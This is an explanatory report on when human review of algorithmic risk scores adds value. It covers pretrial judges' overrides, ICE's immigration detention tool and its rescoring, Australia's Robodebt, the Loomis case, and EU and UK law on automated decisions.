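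As in the mid-Atlantic city, the court assigned cases almost at random, so the lenient judges' results help fill in the missing outcomes for the stricter ones. Suppose the most lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and 4 of those miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, at most 9 of the 100 would have. A stricter judge releases 80 people from a similar 100, and 3 miss court, so at most 6 of the 20 detained, or 30%, would have missed court. If the same judge releases people from a high-risk group and 40% of them miss court, the judge can't have applied a single risk cutoff to both groups.

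*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) estimates that at least 20% of the city's 25 busiest judges make systematic mistakes. These judges decided 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. The estimate holds even if the test allows judges to treat defendants differently by race and age. The true share could be higher, since a judge can make mistakes that the test doesn't detect.

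The researchers sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Every judge who failed the test made their worst mistakes on defendants in the two lowest or two highest bands, and most of these mistakes involved Black defendants. These judges behaved as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less in risk than they really did. The test found no mistakes by any judge in the middle six bands.

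The 2022 version of Rambachan's paper simulates what would have happened if an algorithm had replaced the judges who made mistakes. Because of the missing outcomes, it compares the worst results that the data allow. When the algorithm replaced these judges only in the four extreme bands, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better, whatever weight an unnecessary detention was given relative to a missed hearing. When it replaced them in every case, the results could be up to 25% worse. Full replacement didn't help when that weight was between 0.3 and 0.8. In the middle bands, the judges may have had information that the algorithm lacked.

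This fits the argument for human review near the threshold only loosely, because six bands cover far more than the borderline cases. It also suggests that people should not review some of the cases that seem to need it least, where the recorded facts point strongly one way.

The test allows a judge to be more lenient towards some groups, such as young defendants, but assumes that facts such as the criminal record matter only because they help to predict missed hearings. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that family circumstances could make this assumption false. If a judge releases a high-risk father because his children depend on him, the test may count a deliberate act of mercy as a mistake. New York also changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

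Courts would probably find the simulated policy's automatic release of people in the lowest risk bands, which takes away nobody's liberty, much easier to accept than its automatic detention of those in the highest. Automatic detention would jail people without a judge having decided to, including some who would have come back to court.

### Consistency and who may override

Reviewing all 10,000 cases in the first row of the table changes 950 outcomes, almost one in ten, but removes only 50 errors. A different reviewer might have decided most of those 950 cases differently. Reviewing only the doubtful cases works much better, because it changes 370 outcomes and removes 230 errors.

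Judges' decisions can be very inconsistent. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) note in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released defendants at a rate almost 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.

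Much of what discretion produces may be a different set of rules for each judge, although people often defend it as a way to give each case individual attention. After Manchanda and colleagues removed the decisions they couldn't explain, a short decision tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 Harris County magistrates, and the trees differed between magistrates. But individual attention was most likely to show in the removed decisions, so this evidence can't rule it out.

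Consistency is less valuable when the model repeats the same error. A tool that leaves out the distance to the courthouse will overestimate the risk of the same employed defendants every time. Different reviewers make different mistakes, so nobody with those characteristics is certain to lose. But if officials find a consistent error, they can correct it for everyone by changing the model once.

A court could try to keep the good overrides by limiting who may make them. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy suits every judge, because the effect depends on the judge's skill, and they ask how to constrain the least skilled. Suppose one judge corrects 50% of the tool's wrong decisions and wrongly changes 3% of its right ones, while another corrects 40% and wrongly changes 8%. The first judge fixes more decisions than she spoils when the tool's error rate is above about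 6%, and the second when it is above about 17%. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, only the first should review every case. The second could still do more good than harm by reviewing a group of doubtful cases in which the tool is wrong 30% of the time.

The legal objection is that courts should treat like cases alike. Two defendants might have the same score and the same good excuse for a missed hearing, but only one might come before a judge with the power to act on it. Defendants' outcomes already depend on which judge they happen to get, as the New York and Harris County figures show. But a difference written into the court's own rules is harder to defend, and judges might see such a rule as an attack on their independence.

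Assigning particular kinds of cases to the skilled judges would answer much of this objection. If every defendant with new evidence about a missed hearing went to the same small panel, similar defendants would have the same chance of an override. The panel would need to sit every day, or some people would spend extra nights in jail waiting. The court would also have to identify the skilled judges from a few hundred cases each, and outcomes would be missing for everyone they detained. If judges knew they were being graded, they might detain more people to avoid the mistakes that show up in the records.

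### Confident errors and the value of a hearing

Selective review leaves many errors uncorrected. In the example, 400 of the tool's 1,000 wrong decisions are among the 8,000 cases that nobody reviews, which is more than the 300 that reviewers correct. Some of the unreviewed errors are high-confidence predictions. A conviction that belongs to another man with the same name can push a score far above the threshold, and a failed database query can push one far below it. A court can't use the formula to detect such errors, because *p* is only as accurate as the court's estimate of where the tool goes wrong.

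A system that learns from its reviewers can permanently overlook some of the model's errors. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends that answer to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some type of question, it stops referring those questions and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. They use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so the system keeps referring the types of question with the fewest reviews. Appeals and random audits can also bring errors made with high confidence to review.

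The formula also leaves out any value a hearing has apart from its effect on errors. Manchanda and colleagues point out that accuracy may not be a court's most important goal, and that people may see a human decision as morally better or more legitimate. A defendant who has explained himself to a judge and heard the reasons for the decision gains something even if the result is the same. One could add this benefit to the formula for each case, but nobody has a good way to decide how many wrongful detentions it should outweigh.

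A court could try having an official hear every defendant, correct any wrong inputs and rerun the score, while letting only certain judges override the result. If the shoplifter's missed hearing was a clerk's error, he would get the right score that afternoon. But if he missed it because he was in hospital, his score would stay the same, and the official who heard his explanation would have no power to override it.

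## How can overrides show that a model needs changing?

A judge who overrides a recommendation changes the decision for one defendant, but the tool will still make the same recommendation about the next person like him. Officials can learn from the override only if somebody records it, works out why the judge disagreed and has the power to change the tool. American immigration officials changed a detention tool to match what their officers were already doing, without checking whether the officers were right. Australian officials kept a faulty debt system running after a tribunal had explained what was wrong with it.

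### What to record, and how to read it

To interpret an override, an analyst needs to know the inputs the tool had at the time, its recommendation, the judge's decision, the reason for it, and the outcome. If a clerk wrongly records that the shoplifter missed a hearing and staff later correct his file, an analyst who sees only the corrected file can't tell what the judge was reacting to. The analyst also needs the same details for cases where the judge agreed with the tool, to compare with the overrides.

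Judges' reasons for overrides are the hardest data to collect. A Kentucky judge could satisfy the law by saying "flight risk" over the phone. In Harris County, the explanations for the magistrates' most puzzling decisions were on the hearing forms, not in the database. Judges could use a short form to record whether they think the risk estimate is wrong and, if so, which fact the tool missed. A judge who thinks the estimate is right but overrides anyway probably wants a different threshold.

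A judge may also override a recommendation because they have better information than the model, or the override can be noise, meaning that another judge (or the same judge on another day) would have followed the recommendation. Each cause tends to produce a different pattern in the log and needs a different response.

| Explanation | Where the overrides cluster | What officials might change |
|---|---|---|
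| Different threshold | In one range of scores, across many kinds of case | The threshold or the release grid |
| Better information | Around a fact that the tool lacks or has wrong | The tool's inputs |
| Noise | Around particular judges or days | Guidance for judges, but not the tool |

These patterns show what judges respond to, but not whether the judges are right. The weaker mid-Atlantic judges were wary of out-of-state addresses, although the address predicted little. In a log of overrides, that wariness would look like information the tool was missing.

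To measure noise, a court could give a sample of overridden cases to second judges who don't know what the first judges decided. If judges override 10% of all recommendations and the second judges also override about 10% of this sample, the original overrides were mostly chance. If the second judges override 60% of the sample, something in those files is leading judges to disagree with the tool.

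### An alarm for unusual months

Outcomes take months to arrive, so a change in the override rate may be the earliest sign of trouble. Suppose the judges in a court decide 400 cases a month and usually override 10% of the recommendations. They will average 40 overrides a month, with some variation by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015

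or 1.5 percentage points. A simple rule is to investigate any month in which the rate is more than three standard errors above normal, which here means above 14.5%, or more than 58 overrides. If nothing has changed and the cases are independent of each other, chance will set off this alarm less than once in 40 years.

Keeping false alarms this rare makes the rule slow to detect small changes. If the true override rate rises to 13%, each month has only about a one-in-six chance of triggering the alarm. Checking once a quarter helps because the limit falls to 12.6% with 1,200 cases. If the true rate is 13%, the observed quarterly rate will exceed that limit about two times in three.

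An alarm for the whole court can also miss a serious local problem. Suppose 40 of the 400 cases come from a courthouse where a new computer system is losing records, and the judges there start overriding half of the recommendations. The override rate for the whole court rises only to 14%. A separate alarm for that courthouse would have a limit of about 24% and would probably go off in the first month. But if the court ran ten such alarms, one would go off by chance about every 20 months.

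An unusually low override rate is also worth investigating. The tool may have improved, but judges may also have stopped checking its recommendations, or someone may have adjusted the tool to match the judges' decisions.

None of these alarms can detect an error that reviewers don't act on. When the software fault at the Allegheny County hotline made scores too high, call workers mostly followed the wrong flags. An alarm also compares each month with the court's norm, so it won't detect a tool that has been wrong from the start.

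### Overrides whose outcomes nobody sees

Because of the selective labels problem, a lenient override eventually produces an outcome and a harsh one never does.

The offence rate among people released against a tool's recommendation doesn't by itself show whether the tool overestimates risk. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 people a 40% risk of a new offence and recommends detaining all of them. Judges release 500, and 125 of those, or 25%, commit an offence. The tool may have overestimated the risk, or it may be right about the group as a whole and the judges may be good at picking out the safer half.

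| | If the score is too high | If the judges chose well |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people released | 125 offend (25%) | 125 offend (25%) |
| 500 people detained | 125 would have offended (25%) | 275 would have offended (55%) |
| All 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 400 (40%) |

If the score is too high, officials should lower it. If the judges instead chose well whom to release, the score is accurate on average, and officials should ask the judges what information they have that the tool lacks. Retraining the tool on the released people alone would lower the score to 25% in both cases. In the second case, the retrained tool would underestimate the risk of the people the judges detained, who have a 55% chance of offending.

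Comparing lenient and strict judges can help distinguish these explanations if the court assigns cases roughly at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people with this score. If 23 of them offend, then at most 33 of the 100 would have offended, even if all ten detained people would have done so, and a score of 40% is too high. If 33 of the 90 offend, the true figure is between 33 and 43, and the score may well be right. The judge would need several hundred such cases, because with only 100 the difference could be due to chance.

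Harsh overrides provide much less evidence about whether the tool is wrong. If judges detain 500 people whom the tool scored at 10%, the court's own records cannot show whether 50 or 250 of them would have offended if released. A court where nearly all the overrides are harsh will therefore learn very little about whether the judges' predictions were better than the tool's, even if it logs every override perfectly.

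### Tools trained before a reform

Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue in *Danger Ahead* that bail reform causes drift, a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes. Many American courts adopt a risk tool as part of a wider reform that may also reduce the use of cash bail, send people court date reminders or offer them support. But the tool's training data comes from earlier defendants, who often had to manage without this help. Koepke and Robinson call the tool's outputs "zombie predictions" and warn that they will overstate the risk of release under the new system.

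A court that closely follows an outdated tool takes longer to discover that it is outdated. Suppose reminders reduce the rate of missed hearings from 40% to 30% among people the tool still scores at 40%. If judges release 500 of them, about 150 will miss a hearing instead of the expected 200. That gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the judges mostly follow the tool and release only 50, about 15 will miss a hearing instead of 20, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

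The override rate may not reveal the problem here. If the court introduces the tool and the reminders on the same day, it has no earlier override rate to compare with, so a rate raised by outdated scores will look normal.

Drift after a reform can make scores too low as well as too high. If a court starts to release people it would once have jailed, they may be riskier than the released defendants in the tool's training data, for reasons the tool's inputs don't capture. The court can find out which effect is larger only by checking the scores against outcomes from after the reform.

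### How the immigration detention tool scored people

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people whom the government is trying to deport. In 2012 it began testing a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, and by the end of January 2013 its officers had to use it for nearly every adult they took into custody. The tool was supposed to make decisions more consistent and limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to disappear. Evans and Koulish (2020) describe how it worked in *Manipulating Risk*, using scoring rules they obtained only after suing the government.

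The tool added up points for risk to public safety, mostly from criminal charges and convictions, and separate points for flight risk. Past attempts to avoid deportation raised the flight score, and ties to the community lowered it. The tool converted each total into low, medium or high risk, and a grid matched the two levels to release, detention with the chance of bond, or no recommendation, which left the choice to a supervisor. It recommended detention without bond mainly for people it classed as subject to mandatory detention, such as those with certain criminal grounds for deportation.

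Suppose in 2013 officers arrested a man for driving without a licence, and he had one conviction for the same offence three years earlier. The charge and the conviction would each have added 2 points to his public safety score, and a total of 4 counted as low risk. Four facts would have lowered his flight score: he lived with his family (1 point), had a child who was a US citizen (2), had been at the same address for years (1) and held valid identification (1). The resulting score of −5 also counted as low risk, so the tool would have recommended release. If he had moved house a month before the arrest, he would have scored −4, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor.

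A supervisor reviewed every case and could override the tool's recommendation by writing down a reason. If the tool made no recommendation, the supervisor did not have to give a reason.

### What the early overrides showed

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, examined the tool. Its 2015 report, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, gives the results for 228,095 decisions between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013.

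| Tool's recommendation | Detained without bond | Detained, bond allowed | Released under supervision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
| Detain, allow bond | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| None | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |
| Total | 178,073 | 30,436 | 19,586 | 228,095 |

Officers overrode the tool 49,861 times. ICE reported this as 21.9% of cases, but its total included 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Without those cases, the rate was 26.8%.

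About 87% of the overrides were harsher than the recommendation, and nearly all of these replaced a chance of bond with detention without bond. Officers overrode only 2% of the recommendations to detain without bond. The tool recommended release in fewer than 1% of cases. Nearly two thirds of the people ICE released had no recommendation from the tool, so their releases could not count as overrides.

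According to Evans and Koulish, the largest cause of overrides in early 2013 was expedited removal, a fast procedure that lets officers order some recent arrivals deported without a hearing. The tool was recommending bond for people in this procedure, and supervisors were changing the result to detention without bond. ICE treated detention as mandatory in these cases, so the overrides exposed a mistake in the tool's rules. ICE had corrected it by August 2013.

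Drunk driving was the second-largest cause. In about 30% of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction, supervisors refused bond although the tool had recommended allowing it. Some field offices always refused bond to these people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. The supervisors may have known about a danger that the tool had missed, or they may just have been following local habit. ICE could have looked at what happened to the drivers whom the more lenient offices released on bond, much as a court can compare lenient and strict judges. The offices might have had different kinds of cases, but the comparison would still have given ICE some evidence about risk.

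### The rescoring that reduced overrides

In January 2014 ICE changed the tool's scoring. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE told field offices in a memo that the new version would fit its priorities and the decisions officers were already making, and that supervisors should need to override it less often. ICE based the changes on supervisors' past decisions to detain people with criminal records. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people the tool had rated low risk had been committing new crimes after release.

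ICE lowered the top of the low-risk range for public safety from 4 points to 3. With the same 4 points, the unlicensed driver would now have been a medium risk, and the tool would have left his case to a supervisor. A supervisor who detained him in 2013 would have had to explain the override, but one who detained him in 2014 would not have had to give a reason, and ICE's statistics would not have counted the detention as an override.

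Some of the changes made the tool more lenient. Family ties and a settled address now took more points off the flight score, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low public safety risk and a medium flight risk. But it now recommended detention with no chance of bond for many people with a high public safety risk.

From January to August 2014 the override rate was 7.6%. ICE presented the fall to the inspector general as evidence that it was measuring and improving the tool. But ICE could easily have reduced overrides without learning anything about risk. If the tool had left the same 41,971 cases to officers in 2012–13 but recommended detention without bond for everybody else, officers would have overridden it 25,624 times, or about half as often as they overrode the real tool.

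The DHS Office of Inspector General replied that ICE's measures tested whether the recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make". ICE headquarters was not checking how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release. It was also not checking how often immigration judges, who can review many of ICE's detention decisions, granted bond to people ICE had refused to release.

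ICE answered that the tool was never meant to predict what immigration judges would do. Its main goals were to make decisions more consistent and transparent and to align them with ICE policy. ICE also argued that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. This is a reasonable defence of a tool that applies a policy, since officials can fairly judge it by whether it does so. But a tool that reports levels of risk must also assess risk accurately, and agreement with officers can't show that it does. The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions made a similar mistake when it counted a flag on a benefit claim as correct whenever staff refused the payment.

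Consistency was also a weak justification for this rescoring. If one office detains every drunk driver and another sets bond, a national score can't match both. Moving the score toward the average of officers' decisions may reduce overrides but leave the differences between offices in place.

### How enforcement priorities replaced risk

In February 2015 ICE rebuilt the scores around President Obama's new deportation priorities. Evans and Koulish report that entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high-risk rating. ICE removed several factors that were more obviously related to flight, such as whether someone had absconded before or had a lawyer.

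Suppose a man with no criminal record crossed the border in March 2014 and was living at a stable address with his family, including a child who was a US citizen. Under the 2014 rules, his ties would have made him a low flight risk, and the tool would have recommended release. Under the 2015 rules, he would have received 14 points for his date of entry and lost 3 for his ties, and the total of 11 would have made him a high flight risk. The tool would then have left his case to a supervisor. If his public safety score had been medium, it would have recommended detention without bond.

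The 2015 version did correct one exaggerated risk by no longer adding points for minor traffic offences. The tool would again have recommended releasing the unlicensed driver if he had arrived before 2014. It also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

The change made overrides harder to interpret. A supervisor who released a recent arrival despite a "high" flight risk might have expected him to attend his hearings, or might have disagreed with the policy of detaining recent arrivals. An analyst who saw only the risk level and the decision could not have known the reason.

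In the months after President Trump took office in January 2017, officers began to depart from the tool's release recommendations. On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. It could only recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor, and it made referrals two thirds less often than before. As a result, it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

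*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. People assessed in early June were probably much like those assessed a few days later, so a sudden drop in releases most likely came from the new software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and when they tried to release someone, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. The data can't separate the effect of the missing release recommendation from the effect of changes that ICE made to the flight scores at the same time.

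Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost none of the detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that officers may lack the independence to override detention recommendations because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. Officers almost always agreed with the 2017 tool, so it was a success by the measure ICE had offered the inspector general.

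The New York field office departed from the tool less than 1% of the time after 2017, according to The Intercept (2020). But when detainees there finally saw an immigration judge, the judge released about 40% of them on bond, according to a lawsuit against ICE. Evans and Koulish report that immigration judges nationally had denied bond in about 54% of hearings since 2001, so they allowed it in nearly half.

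A decision to allow bond doesn't prove that detention was a mistake, and people who ask for a hearing may have stronger cases than those who don't. Still, ICE could have learned about the people it had chosen to detain from these rulings and from what people did after paying the bond. Otherwise, it would never have seen how they behaved after release.

### The 2024 inspection and the present position

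The inspector general reviewed the tool again in June 2024. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that ICE officers skipped the assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people (33%) in the 2023 fiscal year. The Newark and New York offices completed every required assessment, but the Denver office completed only about a quarter. Some officers in offices that completed few assessments said that each office could "do things their way".

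Over two years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. In 71% of a sample of 266 of these cases, officers and supervisors had not adequately justified the release. The inspector general was concerned that ICE might be releasing dangerous people. But these cases were also ICE's best chance to test the tool, because what each person did after release could show whether the recommendation to detain was right. Without a proper reason on file, ICE could not easily tell whether officers had released someone because they had better information than the tool, because they were careless, or because there were too few beds.

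In January 2017, a few months before it removed the release recommendation, ICE disbanded the office that oversaw the tool, and for years it did not give the job to another office. It accepted the inspector general's advice to put an office in charge and to write a formal policy on when to use the tool and how to justify departures from the tool's recommendations.

Since then, ICE has claimed a much wider power to detain people regardless of their risk. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the new guidance to 8 July 2025. According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), the guidance subjects nearly everyone who entered the country without inspection to mandatory detention, however long ago they arrived. A low risk score would no longer be a ground for releasing them.

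A federal appeals court in New York rejected the policy in April 2026 (Montova-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). By September, hundreds of federal judges had ruled against it, according to *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026), and the Supreme Court seemed likely to have the final say. The Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* describes immigration detention levels as unprecedented. If the Supreme Court upholds the policy, the override rate for the people it covers will provide no information about risk, because officers will have no choice to make.

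### When officials ignore the correction

ICE changed its tool to fit its officers' decisions without evidence that those decisions were right. In Australia, a tribunal gave the government good legal reasons to change Robodebt, an automated system meant to identify people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, but the government kept using it. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, describes what happened.

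Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, but the tax office's records showed only their total income over a longer period, usually a year. If a person didn't supply payslips or other details, Robodebt spread the income evenly over that period. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would give her an income of $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system would therefore count $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits and issue a demand for repayment.

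No threshold could have fixed this, because the fault was in the method. Average income can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight unless their earnings were steady, and people who move in and out of work are especially likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review the department's decisions. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in a series of cases that averaging alone could not prove that a debt existed. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have led to a public ruling at the tribunal's next level, but decisions at the first level weren't published, so the department could accept defeat in each case and keep using averaging against everybody else. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about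 to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

An alarm based on the override rate would have missed this. The few rulings covered only a tiny fraction of the debts, partly because few people appealed. But their reasoning applied to every debt that rested on averaging, so one ruling should have been enough to make the department examine the whole system. An agency therefore has to read the reasons for overrides as well as count the overrides, and send any reason that challenges the method to someone who can stop or change the system.

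Similarly, the Royal Commission recommended that the departments responsible for benefits identify tribunal decisions that raised important questions of law or policy and bring them to their senior lawyers' attention. It also recommended publishing the most significant first-level decisions so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them.

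## What does the law require before a review counts as human?

In the best-known American judgment, the court mainly considered whether a judge kept the final say. European Union law generally bans important decisions that no person has meaningfully considered, and some of its rules also cover what reviewers must know and be able to do.

### Loomis and the judge's final say

The American judgment is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and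 the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected, among other things, that the owner kept the scoring method secret, so he couldn't check it. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could have pointed out a wrong input that way, but he couldn't have shown how much it changed his score.

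He also argued that the scores described a group of similar offenders rather than him. The court agreed that a sentence determined by such a score might be unconstitutional, but it relied on the judge to prevent this. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't take into account. The court expected judges to use the same kind of discretion.

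It therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not determine whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together. If a judge decides that a man like Loomis can't be supervised safely in the community, he goes to prison, so the score can still contribute to the decision to imprison him, even though judges may not use it to make that decision.

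The court also required a written warning in every background report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must state that the scoring method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers didn't design it for sentencing. A judge who reads the warning knows to be careful, but can't tell from it whether a particular defendant's score is wrong or by how much.

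The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway, partly because the judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, but neither he nor anyone else could test that claim. Researchers in Dane County needed a randomised trial to estimate how much a printout changed a judge's decisions, and even then they could estimate only the average effect.

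Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also objected that the court had refused a brief from the company behind COMPAS, even though the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the justices' questions about how the tool worked.

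### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some automated decisions, whether or not a court is involved. Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one. The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

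Article 22 doesn't apply if someone meaningfully reviews a case before the decision. If a machine lawfully decides alone under a contract or with consent, the person affected has the right afterwards to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with a token review, such as paying someone to approve every score. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

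The EU's Court of Justice widened the ban in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described the calculation only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

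In another 2025 case, the court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, an organisation that considers these a trade secret must take that claim to a court or regulator and can't simply refuse to explain. Loomis had no such right to an explanation of COMPAS.

The judgment sets no threshold for how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If EU law applied, the immigration office in New York that departed from its tool less than 1% of the time would probably count as drawing strongly on it by that standard, while the mid-Atlantic judges, who overrode about half of the recommendations to detain, probably would not.

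But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, since the Dane County judge usually made the same choice as the tool even without seeing its recommendation. The best way to show that officials draw strongly on a score is to compare their decisions with and without it, but few agencies collect that evidence.

The GDPR covers benefit offices and child-protection agencies, but generally not police or criminal courts when they deal with crime. A separate EU directive covers that work. It similarly bans decisions based only on automated processing unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

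### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. According to the summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low. It permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The case followed complaints by 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022.

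Uber has appealed and disputes part of the account. It told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that its suspensions over suspected fraud were usually short and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The authority's deputy chair said that a person should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). But the case doesn't settle how good the review has to be. The French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". If Uber had employed someone to approve each suspension in a few seconds,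 the Dutch authority would have had to decide whether that approval was meaningful.

### What reviewers must check in air passenger screening

The Court of Justice described the review in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or other authorities.

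The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found the automated match wrong for at least five out of six people identified. If the reviewers were right, the system's precision was at most about 17%. Without the review, the authorities would have received at least five wrong names for every correct one. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous passengers the system missed.

The court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading of it. Because so many matches were wrong, each country must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated system is discriminating. The criteria should also lead reviewers within the unit to treat passengers consistently.

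The unit must document its processing so that it can monitor itself and others can check whether it acted lawfully. If the human review and the automated match disagree, the authorities must give preference to the human review. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human involvement. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had matched a passenger, which could prevent the passenger from challenging the match in court.

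### The British rules and the duty to inquire

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restriction largely remains for decisions that use specially protected data such as health records, so it still matters for disability benefits.

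Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The article doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

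Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions would probably pass this test when they decide on flagged requests for benefit advances, because they don't see the model's risk rating and have to judge each request themselves. It is less clear whether an official would pass if they saw the rating, spent a minute on each file and refused nearly everyone flagged.

The change moves much of the human review from before the decision to after it, when only people who ask for a review get one. But they usually have information to add, such as a payslip or a hospital letter, that a reviewer checking scores in advance might never see.

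These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. They do not cover an official who reads a file together with an AI recommendation and then decides, but an older rule of British public law may still apply. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that the education secretary had no grounds to force Tameside council to go ahead with a school reorganisation. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

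This Tameside duty falls on whoever exercises the power, whatever advice they receive. The argument for applying it to AI is that an official can't reasonably rely on a risk score without finding out what it measures, how often it is wrong and which important facts it leaves out. An official told that a claimant is "high risk" might have to ask whether that means a 5% or a 60% chance of fraud.

A 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition gives some support for this. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not think this was enough.

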